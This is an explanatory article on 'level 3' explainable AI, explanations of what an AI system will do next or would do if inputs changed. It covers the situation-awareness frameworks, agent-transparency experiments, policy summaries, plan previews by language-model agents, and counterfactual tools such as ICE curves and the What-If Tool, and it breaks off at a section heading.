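# Level 3 explainable AI: explaining what an AI system will do next and what it would do if things changed

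## What is a level 3 explanation?

Explainable AI is research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use or oversee them. Much of it explains decisions a system has already made, for example by showing which patches of an X-ray led a classifier to report a fracture. A level 3 explanation is about behaviour that has not happened: what an AI system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for it to give another outcome.

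The numbering comes from a framework that Sanneman and Shah, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first published in 2020 and expanded in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022). The framework sorts explanations by what a person working with the system needs to know. The definition of explainable AI that they adopt, from Gunning and Aha (2019), already requires systems to "convey an understanding of how they will behave in the future". Sanneman and Shah make this requirement a separate level and specify what it covers.

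### From situation awareness to levels of explanation

The levels are older and come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In that field, *situation awareness* means a person's knowledge of what is going on around them and what is about to happen. Interest in it grew with cockpit automation, when pilots had to keep track of an aircraft that was partly flying itself. Mica Endsley gave the most widely cited definition in 1995, which has three parts: perceiving the elements of a situation (level 1), comprehending what they mean (level 2) and projecting their status into the near future (level 3). For example, a pilot might perceive that the altimeter reading is falling, comprehend that the autopilot is in the wrong mode, and project that the aircraft will be below its safe height within a minute.

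Sanneman and Shah apply this scheme to one part of the situation, the behaviour of an AI system:

- Level 1 explanations cover what the system did or is doing, including its decisions.
- Level 2 explanations cover why it acted that way, and what this means in terms of its goals.
- Level 3 explanations cover what it will do next, what it would do in a similar scenario, or what another outcome would require.

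In an invented example, a lending system computes a score, I − 2D, where I is an applicant's income and D is their debt, both in thousands of euros. It approves the loan if the score is 20 or more. An applicant with I = 40 and D = 15 scores 40 − 30 = 10, so the system refuses. The refusal is level 1 information. The 30 points taken off for debt are level 2 information, and the fact that the system would approve the same applicant with a debt of 10 is level 3 information.

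Sanneman and Shah define level 3 broadly. It covers what the system will do next if nothing intervenes, what it would do if its inputs, parameters, constraints or objective weights changed, and how it would respond to things people might do. It also covers which changes would produce an outcome the user wants. For the loan rule, a smaller debt would be a changed input. A lower approval threshold would be a changed parameter. If the bank approved scores of 10 or more, the same applicant would get the loan without repaying any debt. A ban on lending to anyone with a debt above 12 would be an added constraint, and this applicant would then be refused even with an income of 60. The framework applies to learned classifiers as well as planners and robots, and level 3 content can take the form of a sentence, a map or a single number.

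### Forward and backward questions

Sanneman and Shah distinguish two kinds of reasoning that level 3 explanations support. *Forward simulation* means working out what the system would do after a given change. *Backward reasoning* means working out what would produce a desired outcome. In the loan example, "What if the debt were 12?" is a forward question. The result is 40 − 24 = 16, which is below 20, so the system would still refuse the loan. "What would get this applicant approved?" is a backward question, and answering it means solving I − 2D ≥ 20. If income stays at 40, debt must fall to 10 or less. If debt stays at 15, income must rise to 50 or more. Changing both can also work, such as an income of 44 with a debt of 12.

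For a fixed rule like this one, a forward question has exactly one answer, which takes one calculation to find. A backward question can have many answers, so someone has to choose among them. It can also have none. For example, an applicant with an income of 15 cannot reach a score of 20 even by paying off all their debt.

The distinction is older than the framework. *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) lists five questions that users ask about software that acts on what it senses: what the system did, why it did that, why it did not do something else, what it would do if some condition held, and how to get it to do a particular thing. The later framework puts "what" at level 1, "why" and "why not" at level 2, and "what if" and "how to" at level 3.

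Lim, Dey and Avrahami also gave a procedure for answering each of the level 3 questions when the model is a decision tree, a series of branching tests that ends in an output. For example, a phone might decide whether to ring by first checking the calendar. If no meeting is under way, it rings for everyone, and during a meeting it rings only for callers on a favourites list. To answer "what if a favourite called during a meeting?", the software runs the tree on the hypothetical input and reports the result without acting on it, so the phone stays silent while the screen shows "would ring". To answer "how can I get it to ring?", the software searches for a branch that ends in ringing and lists the conditions on that branch. Two branches qualify, one with no meeting and one with a meeting and a favourite caller.

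Later taxonomies keep the two questions separate. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists them among six common types of explanation, and its "how to" explanations can involve changes to the model as well as to the input.

### Why the reasons may not be enough

As Sanneman and Shah define them, level 2 explanations answer a "why" question about one decision, often compared with one alternative that the user has in mind, and they may reveal only a little of the model. For example, "Debt counted most against you" is a true reason for refusing the loan, but the applicant can't tell from it whether paying back 3 thousand euros would be enough (it would not) or 5 thousand (it would). If a level 2 explanation laid out the whole loan rule, the applicant could work out every level 3 answer by hand.

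LIME has the same gap. It approximates a complex classifier around one input with a simpler model, to show which features mattered most for that output. Its extension, SP-LIME, selects a set of these local approximations to show more broadly how the classifier behaves. Ideally, a user could study the set and then predict the classifier's output in a new case. Sanneman and Shah warn that supplying enough information this way might be intractable for very complex systems.

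The worked example is a rover that searches another planet for water. It follows a learned exploration policy, classifies rocks from camera images and has limited power. An engineer monitors the rover's health, a scientist monitors its science activities, and both can request new actions during the mission.

| | Engineer | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Terrain, current battery level, current path plan, next science action | Next science action, image of the rock, its classification |
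| Level 2 | Cost of each path, battery use for the current path and for each science action | Features behind the classification, such as colour; the classifier's sensitivity to light |
| Level 3 | Farthest distance the rover can cover on its current charge; charge left after each possible science activity | Classification the system would give under different lighting |

Someone who knows the current charge, and how much power each drive and each experiment takes, could in principle work out whether the rover will reach the next stop and still complete its task there. Sanneman and Shah grant that a very skilled engineer might manage this. But getting from level 2 to level 3 often takes calculations that people cannot do by hand or in the time they have, and in those cases Sanneman and Shah want the system to supply the result. Whether a level 2 explanation is enough therefore depends on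 the user's skill and available time as much as on the explanation.

A scientist who knows that the classifier is sensitive to light has reason to be wary of its label for a rock photographed at dusk, but can't predict from that alone what label the same rock would get at noon.

### Deciding what each person must know, and testing it

Neither person needs the whole table. Extra information takes attention, and irrelevant information can make a team's work worse. To decide who needs what, Sanneman and Shah recommend *goal-directed task analysis*, a procedure Endsley describes. The designer lists the major goals of each person's job, then the sub-goals under each goal, then the decisions each sub-goal requires. Finally, the designer writes down the information needed for each decision, at all three levels.

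For the rover's engineer, the chain might run from keeping the vehicle healthy, to never stranding it between stops, to deciding whether to allow the next drive. To decide, the engineer needs to know the present charge, the power the drive will use, and whether the charge is forecast to cover both the drive and the experiment at the end of it. The engineer does not need to know the colour of the rocks. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on how people and AI systems might work together in US military operations, notes that designers have long used systematic methods of this kind to set requirements for each role in fields such as military aviation and command and control.

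The list of requirements can also be used to test how well a person understands the situation. In SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, an experimenter runs a simulation of the task, freezes it at random moments and asks the person questions from the list. Because the simulation has a definite state, the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong instead of relying on how well people think they understand. Sanneman and Shah suggest three questions for the engineer while the rover is driving between two sites. The level 1 question is what the current battery level is, the level 2 question is how much power it takes to get to the next location, and the level 3 question is whether the rover has enough battery to get there and perform the science task.

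Two studies reported in Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* found that the technique was not intrusive, despite the concern that the interruptions might disturb what they are supposed to measure.

The importance of the scores for the work itself is less settled. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. Critics object that the analysis kept only positive, statistically significant correlations, which made its conclusion almost inevitable. Sanneman and Shah make the weaker claim that situation awareness is necessary but not sufficient for good team performance.

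Level 3 questions also need an answer key that records what the system actually does in each case. The experimenter can find out what the rover will do next by letting the simulation continue. But to find out what it would have done on softer ground, someone has to run the system on that changed case, because the original simulation doesn't contain the answer.

### An earlier model without counterfactuals

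Endsley's levels had already guided the design of AI interfaces. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what an interface should show the operator of an autonomous agent such as an unmanned vehicle. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considers when planning. Level 3 covers its projection of the future: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those forecasts.

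Level 3 in Chen and colleagues' framework leaves out counterfactual cases, which are the main thing Sanneman and Shah added. A vehicle's planned route, displayed with an 80% chance of arriving on time, is level 3 information in both frameworks, but the route it would take if a bridge were closed is level 3 only in Sanneman and Shah's. Chen and colleagues do mention a "what if" mode, in which operators compare several solutions, as one of four general features of transparent automation, but not as part of level 3. Sanneman and Shah also move goals from level 1 to level 2, reasoning that an agent's goals help to explain what it is doing.

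Uncertainty is harder to confine to one level than the 2014 model suggests. The National Academies describe a scheme by Endsley and Jones in which it arises at every stage: in the data, in the system's interpretation of them, in projections of future events, and in whether a chosen action will work. For example, a forecast that the rover will reach its next stop can be wrong because the battery sensor is faulty, even if the terrain model is good.

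Chen and colleagues also gave up the idea that the levels must build on one another. In Endsley's account, a person's projection depends on perception and comprehension. Chen and colleagues argue that an interface can leave out level 2, because an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3) to make a good enough decision.

### Where the borders lie

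Sanneman and Shah count a plan as level 1 when a planning program has merely output it and as level 3 when an agent is carrying it out, even if the steps are identical. If a planning program produces a delivery schedule for a manager, displaying the schedule just shows the program's output. Once a robot is working through the schedule, the remaining steps are a forecast of what the robot will do. The rule is sensible but hard to apply consistently. The rover example lists the current path plan and the next science action under level 1, although the mission is under way and the definition of level 3 begins with a system's next action.

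"Why not" questions are also hard to assign to a level. Explaining why one outcome happened rather than another is level 2, while explaining what change would bring about the other outcome is level 3. Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, describe contrastive and counterfactual explanations as pretty similar, and for simple models that seems right. A single division can convert "the score fell 10 points short" into "a debt 5 thousand lower would have been enough". There may be no such shortcut for a large neural network, so the distinction between the two levels matters more there.

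Endsley's levels classify states of mind, since projection is something a pilot does. Sanneman and Shah's levels classify the informational content of explanations, which in their words "support but are not equivalent to" situation awareness. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish cognitive requirements from requirements on an interface. An operator who is busy elsewhere can therefore anticipate nothing even with a level 3 explanation on the screen, and a skilled engineer can anticipate correctly without one. Sanneman and Shah's framework is not entirely strict about this, since it also counts a robot's predictable movements as level 3 because of what an observer can infer from them. For explanations in words or numbers, though, the level depends on the content, and whether they improve anyone's predictions has to be tested.

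An explanation's content alone is often enough to determine its level. *NARRATE* (2026), a dataset of explanations that Australian drivers gave in the car and after the drive, labels which explanations express perception, comprehension or projection. Projection is the least common. A small language model trained on the text identified projection with a score of 0.863, compared with 0.773 for always guessing the majority label, so the wording gives some indication of whether an explanation expresses projection.

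The same three words can also describe a machine's understanding of its surroundings. *AI Awareness* (2025) uses them this way for a self-driving car that monitors nearby vehicles, interprets road conditions and predicts hazards. The car's forecast that a cyclist will swerve is a projection about the road, but it is not a level 3 explanation, because that would tell a person what the car itself is going to do.

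Some authors would not call this information an explanation. The National Academies reserve "explainability" for backward-looking information about the logic behind an action, and put planned actions and predicted outcomes under transparency. The dispute is partly about words, but it also bears on when operators need the information. The National Academies committee expects operators under time pressure to rely mainly on live displays and to absorb explanations of past reasoning in quieter moments, whereas a forecast of the next manoeuvre has to reach them before the manoeuvre happens.

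Some users need level 3 more than others. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) suggest that levels 1 and 2 are perhaps more essential for people in self-driving cars, because passengers care most about the scene the car is passing through. They offer this as a conjecture, and it fits poorly with a study in their own review, which found that drivers preferred explanations just before the car acted rather than afterwards. An explanation given before the car acts has to include what the car is about to do, which is level 3 content.

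## How can an agent show what it will do next, and does that help?

Some agents plan a sequence of steps before they act. A delivery robot that plans this way stores its route, so its interface can draw the rest of the route on a map and list the remaining stops.

Other agents don't store a sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and it usually produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might be in. The agent chooses its tenth action only when it reaches the tenth state, so anyone who wants to know that action earlier has to run the policy in a simulator or search through it.

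### Displaying plans and forecasts

A plan lists actions but not their outcomes. To forecast the outcomes, the agent needs a model of its surroundings, which it uses to simulate the planned steps in order, starting from the present state. Suppose a planetary rover has 60 units of charge left. The next drive will use 15 to 25 units, and the experiment at the end of it will use 20. The interface could show the remaining charge as a single forecast of 20 units or as a range from 15 to 25.

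The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. It chooses between actions such as moving on, going around an obstacle and seeking cover, and predicts how each would affect its resources. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes how the robot's display shows these predictions. One red block next to an icon means low predicted use of a resource, two mean moderate use and three mean severe use. A solid block beside a half-transparent one means that low use is certain and moderate use is possible. When a hazard's location is uncertain, a larger shaded area surrounds its icon.

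An agent can also give this information in words. In an experiment by Stowers and colleagues, an agent that planned searches with unmanned vehicles predicted which vehicle would arrive first. It then stated that the length of the search was uncertain and that it was assuming a quick one. An operator who knows the terrain can check such an assumption more easily than a bare probability.

### Summarising a policy by its important moments

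Nobody can watch every simulation of a learned policy, and most of the footage would be dull, such as an hour of a self-driving car in a traffic jam. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) proposed an algorithm that picks out short clips of the agent in states where its choice of action matters most.

The algorithm uses the agent's *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action available there:

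I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For example, in an empty corridor, Pac-Man's expected score might be 100 points for going left and 98 for going right, which gives an importance of 2. Next to a ghost, it might be 95 for running away and 20 for going towards the ghost, which gives an importance of 75.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of each state as it comes up. It keeps a fixed number of clips. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one in it only if the new state is more important. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulations and kept five clips. Each clip covered 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important moment. To prevent overlap, the algorithm left a gap of 50 states before considering another clip.

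Important states often resemble one another, so a summary could consist of five narrow escapes from ghosts. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one. A new narrow escape can then replace an earlier one, and a less important but different moment, such as eating a power pellet, can stay in the summary.

To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents without seeing their scores and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play. They were 2.4 times as high as with random clips,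 but this advantage was significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the strongest agent. Amir and Amir suspect this was because it took more risks early on, which viewers mistook for bad play.

In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS tripled the odds of a correct choice compared with random clips, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised them about fivefold. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest comparison, between the two weakest agents.

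Amir and Amir's experiments show that a few well-chosen clips help people judge how good an agent is, but they don't show that people can predict what it will do, such as which way it will turn at a junction. Amir and Amir suggest testing such predictions as a further way to evaluate summaries. People's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, they chose the better of the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

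The importance measure has weaknesses too. It relies on the agent's own Q-values, so a badly trained agent may give a dangerous state a low score, and the summary will then omit a moment that a human would especially want to see. In a domain with many possible actions, almost every state has at least one terrible action that the agent would never consider, so the gap between the best and worst Q-values no longer does much to distinguish important states. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that if two agents act alike in the states that matter most, people comparing them may see summaries that look the same even when one agent is far better overall.

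Later methods choose different moments to show. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes sequences that begin with an action the agent would not have taken and then follow its policy. Another method uses an exploratory policy to reach states the agent did not see in training, then shows how the agent's own policy behaves from each one. Those clips may be more useful to someone about to deploy an agent in a new environment than highlights of situations it saw in training. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study of written policy summaries.

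### Asking about a particular case

A summary suits people who don't yet know what to ask, but an engineer who has just watched a robot ignore a part on a conveyor belt has a specific question. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets robots describe their policies and answer general and targeted queries. The system works with controllers written as conditional rules and with policies from reinforcement learning, whether the learned values are stored in a table or in a neural network. It is partly meant to help non-experts diagnose faults.

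Two useful queries are "When will you do X?" and "What will you do in state Y?". For example, suppose four facts describe a robot's situation: whether a part is on the belt, whether the gripper is empty, whether a person is within reach, and whether the overhead light is on. That makes 16 possible combinations. To answer "When will you pick up a part?", a program can look up the policy's action in all 16 and find that the robot picks up a part in only two. Those two differ only in whether the light is on, so the program leaves the light out and answers, "When a part is on the belt, the gripper is empty and nobody is within reach."

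The program answers "What will you do in state Y?" by starting from the description of the state and looking up the actions. If the engineer asks only what the robot will do when a part is on the belt, eight combinations fit. The robot picks up the part in two of them and waits in the other six, so a useful answer has to include the conditions that determine which it does.

These answers depend on the vocabulary. If the robot also hesitates over shiny parts, and none of the four facts covers shininess, the robot will sometimes pick up a part and sometimes wait in states that the program describes identically. A policy that acts on camera images has too many states to list, so the program has to work from a sample, and its answer may be wrong for a state outside that sample.

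### Do displayed forecasts improve people's predictions?

The Squad Member experiments tested whether seeing a robot's projections helps people make better projections themselves. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 college students into three groups. One group saw the robot's current status, a second also saw information about its reasoning, and a third saw all of this plus its projections and their uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in their answers to questions about the situation, but with so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

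In a later experiment, Selkowitz and colleagues had every participant use four versions of the display, in varying order. This design is more sensitive because it compares each person with themselves. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot, and answered questions in the style of SAGAT, the freeze-and-ask test. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency and Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reports that people predicted the robot's future state better when the display showed projections as well as the robot's status and reasoning. They also understood the robot's reasoning better, although the projections added no information about that reasoning. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for 6 to 7% of the variation in scores. Participants reported no extra workload.

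Adding uncertainty information brought no further gain. Bhaskara does not mention a significant difference in prediction scores between the fullest display and any of the others, even the one that showed only status.

Projections may also have improved scores partly because the display had already shown participants the answers. The questions about the future were about the outcomes the robot projected for its actions, and the richer displays showed projected outcomes as icons, so a participant could have done well by remembering the icons. Remembering them is useful in practice, since a soldier who knows that the robot projects a delay can plan around it. But it is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct prediction about a case the display never covered.

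### Do people make better decisions?

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested whether more detailed displays help people decide when to overrule an agent. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. They completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. In three of the eight missions in each block, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

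Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and the gains over the basic one, which together yield this table:

| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Each block had five correct recommendations and three wrong ones, so these rates mean operators chose correctly in about 68%, 80% and 86% of missions. Operators with the basic display did only slightly better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have been right 62.5% of the time. The fuller displays did not slow operators down or increase their workload.

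Almost all of the last improvement came from rejecting bad plans. The fullest display contained statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", which may have prompted operators to check a recommendation they would otherwise have accepted. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe this display as adding projections, including uncertainty, while Bhaskara describes it as adding only uncertainty. Either way, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of a warning that the forecast might be wrong.

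Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a changed interface and separated projections from uncertainty. The first display showed reasoning, the second added projections, and the third also added uncertainty. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that operators again performed best with the fullest display and that their workload did not increase. But this time response times rose significantly, apparently because people spent longer reading. Bhaskara criticises an early report of the experiment for omitting the statistics needed to tell whether projections helped on their own, or whether adding uncertainty helped further. In that report, participants rated the second display as the easiest to use and the third as the hardest.

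Showing uncertainty therefore seems to have helped people judge a recommendation, but not answer questions about a robot. This is plausible because people deciding whether to overrule an agent need to know where it could be wrong, while people asked what a robot predicts need only the prediction.

Forecasts can also make performance worse. In a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a team of soldiers and a robot between checkpoints while trying to conserve fuel and battery power. One display added a bar graph of how each route would affect total use of these resources. People with the graph used significantly more fuel than people who saw only the reasoning. Battery use did not show the same difference.

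None of these experiments tested a forecast without an explanation of the agent's reasoning. As Bhaskara pointed out, this left untested Chen and colleagues' suggestion that hurried operators could do without the reasoning. If the forecast alone helps operators just as much, designers could leave out the reasoning and give them less to read.

### Seventeen experiments with mixed results

The wider evidence has the same gap. A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 experiments in safety-critical settings published between 2000 and the start of 2021. All of them compared displays with more and less information, mostly by adding one kind of information to another. The review defines transparency as showing what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next, so its overall finding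 of a promising but inconsistent benefit covers all three levels of explanation at once.

Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness; some found an improvement and others found no effect. Only two of the 17 found that fuller displays increased workload. Several studies found that people became better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, and none found that they became worse.

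A few experiments tested forecasts more directly. Operators of unmanned aircraft had better situation awareness when the display drew each aircraft's past, present and projected flight path. In another study, a robot announced what it perceived and what it was doing about it, as in "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". Adding the projected result, that this would avoid a collision, made no difference to people's awareness. This may be because the result of avoiding an obstacle is easy to guess, whereas a projected flight path is much harder to work out unaided.

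The most worrying result comes from licensed nuclear operators monitoring automation that carried out the cold start-up of an entire plant. When separate screens showed the current part of the automated sequence, past and ongoing activities, and the actions still to come, operators detected fewer deviations in the plant's processes and verified less of the information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the agent and the plant at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention. In earlier experiments on individual components, where the information appeared next to the equipment it described, operators responded faster and reported less workload.

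Van de Merwe and colleagues found the clearest benefits when people evaluated an agent's proposals or supervised it and could step in. The results were unclear when people only monitored an agent, as in the Squad Member experiments.

The quality of the evidence limits what we can conclude from these studies. Twelve of the 17 used people without expertise in the job, usually students or local residents, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The studies also used different measures. One found that situation awareness improved when measured with SAGAT, which checks people's answers, but not when people rated their own awareness. Some studies reported so few statistics that van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results into a single estimate.

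### Explanations in self-driving cars

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) compared explanations by level in a larger experiment. The participants, 340 licensed US drivers recruited online, watched videos of six unexpected situations in a self-driving car. One group received no explanation. The others received level 1 information, levels 1 and 2, or all three levels, either as text alone or as text that was also read aloud.

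Participants trusted the car most with level 2 explanations, although they also reported a higher workload. They were more satisfied with text alone at levels 1 and 2, but preferred text with voice once the explanation included level 3. The trust result fits Atakishiyev and colleagues' conjecture that levels 1 and 2 matter more than level 3 to people in self-driving cars.

Avetisyan and colleagues designed the level 3 explanations to cover what would happen if the car did not act as it did, so the study doesn't show that people can do without forecasts of the car's behaviour. In a sample test question, a scene with a pedestrian was paused and participants were asked what might need the driver's attention next. The correct answer was that the car might hit the pedestrian. This tests whether someone anticipates a danger on the road, not whether they know that the car will brake, swerve or hand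 over control. The participants were also watching videos, with no steering wheel to take hold of, and high trust could as easily lead to a late reaction as to a good one.

Avetisyan and colleagues cite a study by Du and colleagues that tested something closer to a forecast of the car's own behaviour. When a car was about to hand control back to the driver, information about its future actions made the system seem easier to use and more useful. But Avetisyan and colleagues note there was still no direct evidence that such information improved drivers' situation awareness.

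### Plan previews by language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model can write out its plan in plain language before it books a flight or moves money. The user can then approve or change the plan. The preview protects users only if they notice bad plans and the agent does what the plan says.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan editing and action checking with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment, an alarm and a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The initial plans were flawed for three tasks and good for the other three.

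People were bad at spotting the flawed plans. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97% said they trusted the flawed plan, depending on the task and on whether they could correct actions later. Across all tasks, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.06. One participant reported mostly leaving the default plans alone because they looked fine.

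The currency task shows how hard a flaw in a plan can be to see. The user asked for two transactions, and the plan put both in a single step. The step read well, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction, and no run with the unedited plan succeeded. To catch the mistake, a user had to understand how the agent would turn sentences into actions.

Letting people edit plans did not solve the problem, and it slightly lowered the average quality of the plans across all six tasks. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made some good plans worse. The alarm task started with a correct plan, and after editing, success fell from 95% to 75% when the agent acted on its own and from 89% to 82% when people could also correct its actions.

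The agent also sometimes failed to carry out good plans. In 717 runs the plan covered everything the task required in full detail, but about a third of these runs (235) still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures the agent got a detail of an action wrong, and in nearly half it failed to produce a valid action. It chose the wrong kind of action in less than 3%. Some participants could intervene during these runs, so a few of the errors may have been theirs.

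He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those in use in late 2026, so the failure rate is poor evidence of how often current agents fail. The finding about people is less likely to be out of date. A stronger model should write fewer flawed plans, but nothing in the study suggests that users would be better at noticing the ones that remain.

A correct plan can also leave out an important decision. The plan for the trip to Japan included a step for selecting an itinerary but did not specify which one, and the agent often picked one that conflicted with the request. When the agent acted on its own, no more than 6% of trips came out right, compared with 22 to 23% when people could check each action before it happened, though most people still missed the conflict.

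He et al. propose showing the predicted action next to each step while the user is still editing the plan. In the currency task, users would have seen a single predicted transaction next to a step that described two. The predictions would also give users more to read, and some participants already found the plans too detailed.

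## What would the output be if the input were different?

A forecast covers the situation a system is actually in. The simplest way to find out what the system would do in another situation is to edit the input and run it again. For the loan applicant with an income of 40, changing the debt from 15 to 10 raises the score from 10 to 20 and turns the refusal into an approval. The edited case is a *counterfactual input*, a changed version of an input the system has already handled.

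This method needs no access to the inside of the model, and if the model always gives the same output for the same input, the answer is exact. But it shows only how the model responds to that one input. These two results don't show whether the highest acceptable debt is 10 or 14, or whether it is the same for people who earn more. They also don't show what would happen if the applicant really repaid 5 thousand euros. If the applicant sold a rental flat to raise the money, their income would fall along with their debt, whereas the test changed only the debt.

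### From single answers to curves

Rerunning the model at many values of one input, while holding the other inputs fixed, produces a curve. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named these *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves. If f is the model, x is the value of the input that varies, and cᵢ stands for all the other inputs of case i, then:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, cᵢ)

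For the applicant with an income of 40, the curve for debt is 40 − 2x, which crosses the approval threshold of 20 at a debt of 10.

*Partial dependence* is an older idea, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. It is the average of the individual curves over the N cases in a dataset:

PD(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ)

For three applicants with incomes of 30, 40 and 50, the individual curves are 30 − 2x, 40 − 2x and 50 − 2x, and their average is 40 − 2x. The curves are parallel, so the average has the right slope for everyone. But it crosses the threshold at a debt of 10, which is correct only for the middle applicant. The first can owe up to 5 and the third up to 15.

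The average is much more misleading when the effect of one input depends on another. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which raising an input by one unit lowered the outcome by 5 in about half the cases and raised it by 5 in the rest, depending on the sign of another input. When they trained a model on 1,000 such cases, its partial dependence curve was nearly flat, as if the input didn't matter, while the curves for individual cases sloped steeply up or down.

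The same pattern appeared in a model of a clinical trial. The model predicted how depressed 156 patients would be after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The predictions for the two treatments hardly differed on average, but switching an individual patient's treatment moved the prediction by up to 3 points in either direction, almost 20% of the range of scores in the trial. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

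These curves describe the model, which may have learned a pattern that isn't true of patients. To check, Goldstein and colleagues placed the real plot among 19 others made from simulated data in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone. The real plot was easy to pick out, whereas a random guess would find it only one time in 20.

### Tools for asking what-if questions

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source Google program with a graphical interface for testing how a model's output changes with its input. The user loads a trained model and a dataset, selects a case, changes a value and reruns the model. The program also plots how the output changes as one input varies, for a single case or on average, and can compare two models on the same data.

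In one demonstration, a neural network used census data to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. For one person, raising capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 increased the score for high income from 0.336 to 0.991. Larger gains did not always increase the score, which this edit alone would not reveal. The curve of the score against capital gains shows that the model associated small gains, but not zero gains, with a low income.

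The tool has also exposed faults. A researcher at a large technology company noticed that the curve for one input was flat in every case they examined, although they expected the input to matter a lot. The cause was a previously unnoticed bug that stopped the input from reaching the model in production. Reruns are good at catching such faults because they test how the system actually operates instead of relying on its designers' assumptions.

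MIT students trained a model on Boston police records to imitate officers' decisions about whether to search or frisk people they had stopped. The students found that changing only the officer's ID reversed many of the model's predictions. This is evidence about the police only to the extent that the model imitates them well.

Wexler and colleagues hoped journalists and activists would use the What-If Tool, but it required a trained model and a dataset, so its users turned out to be more technical. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) still describes the What-If Tool as one of the tools most similar to its own, and notes that connecting it to a model takes programming skill. The *Learning Interpretability Tool*, a related program from Google's PAIR research group, is designed mainly for language models but also handles images and tables. Its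 users can test, for example, whether a model's output changes with the tense of a verb or the gender of a pronoun.

### Edits that produce impossible cases

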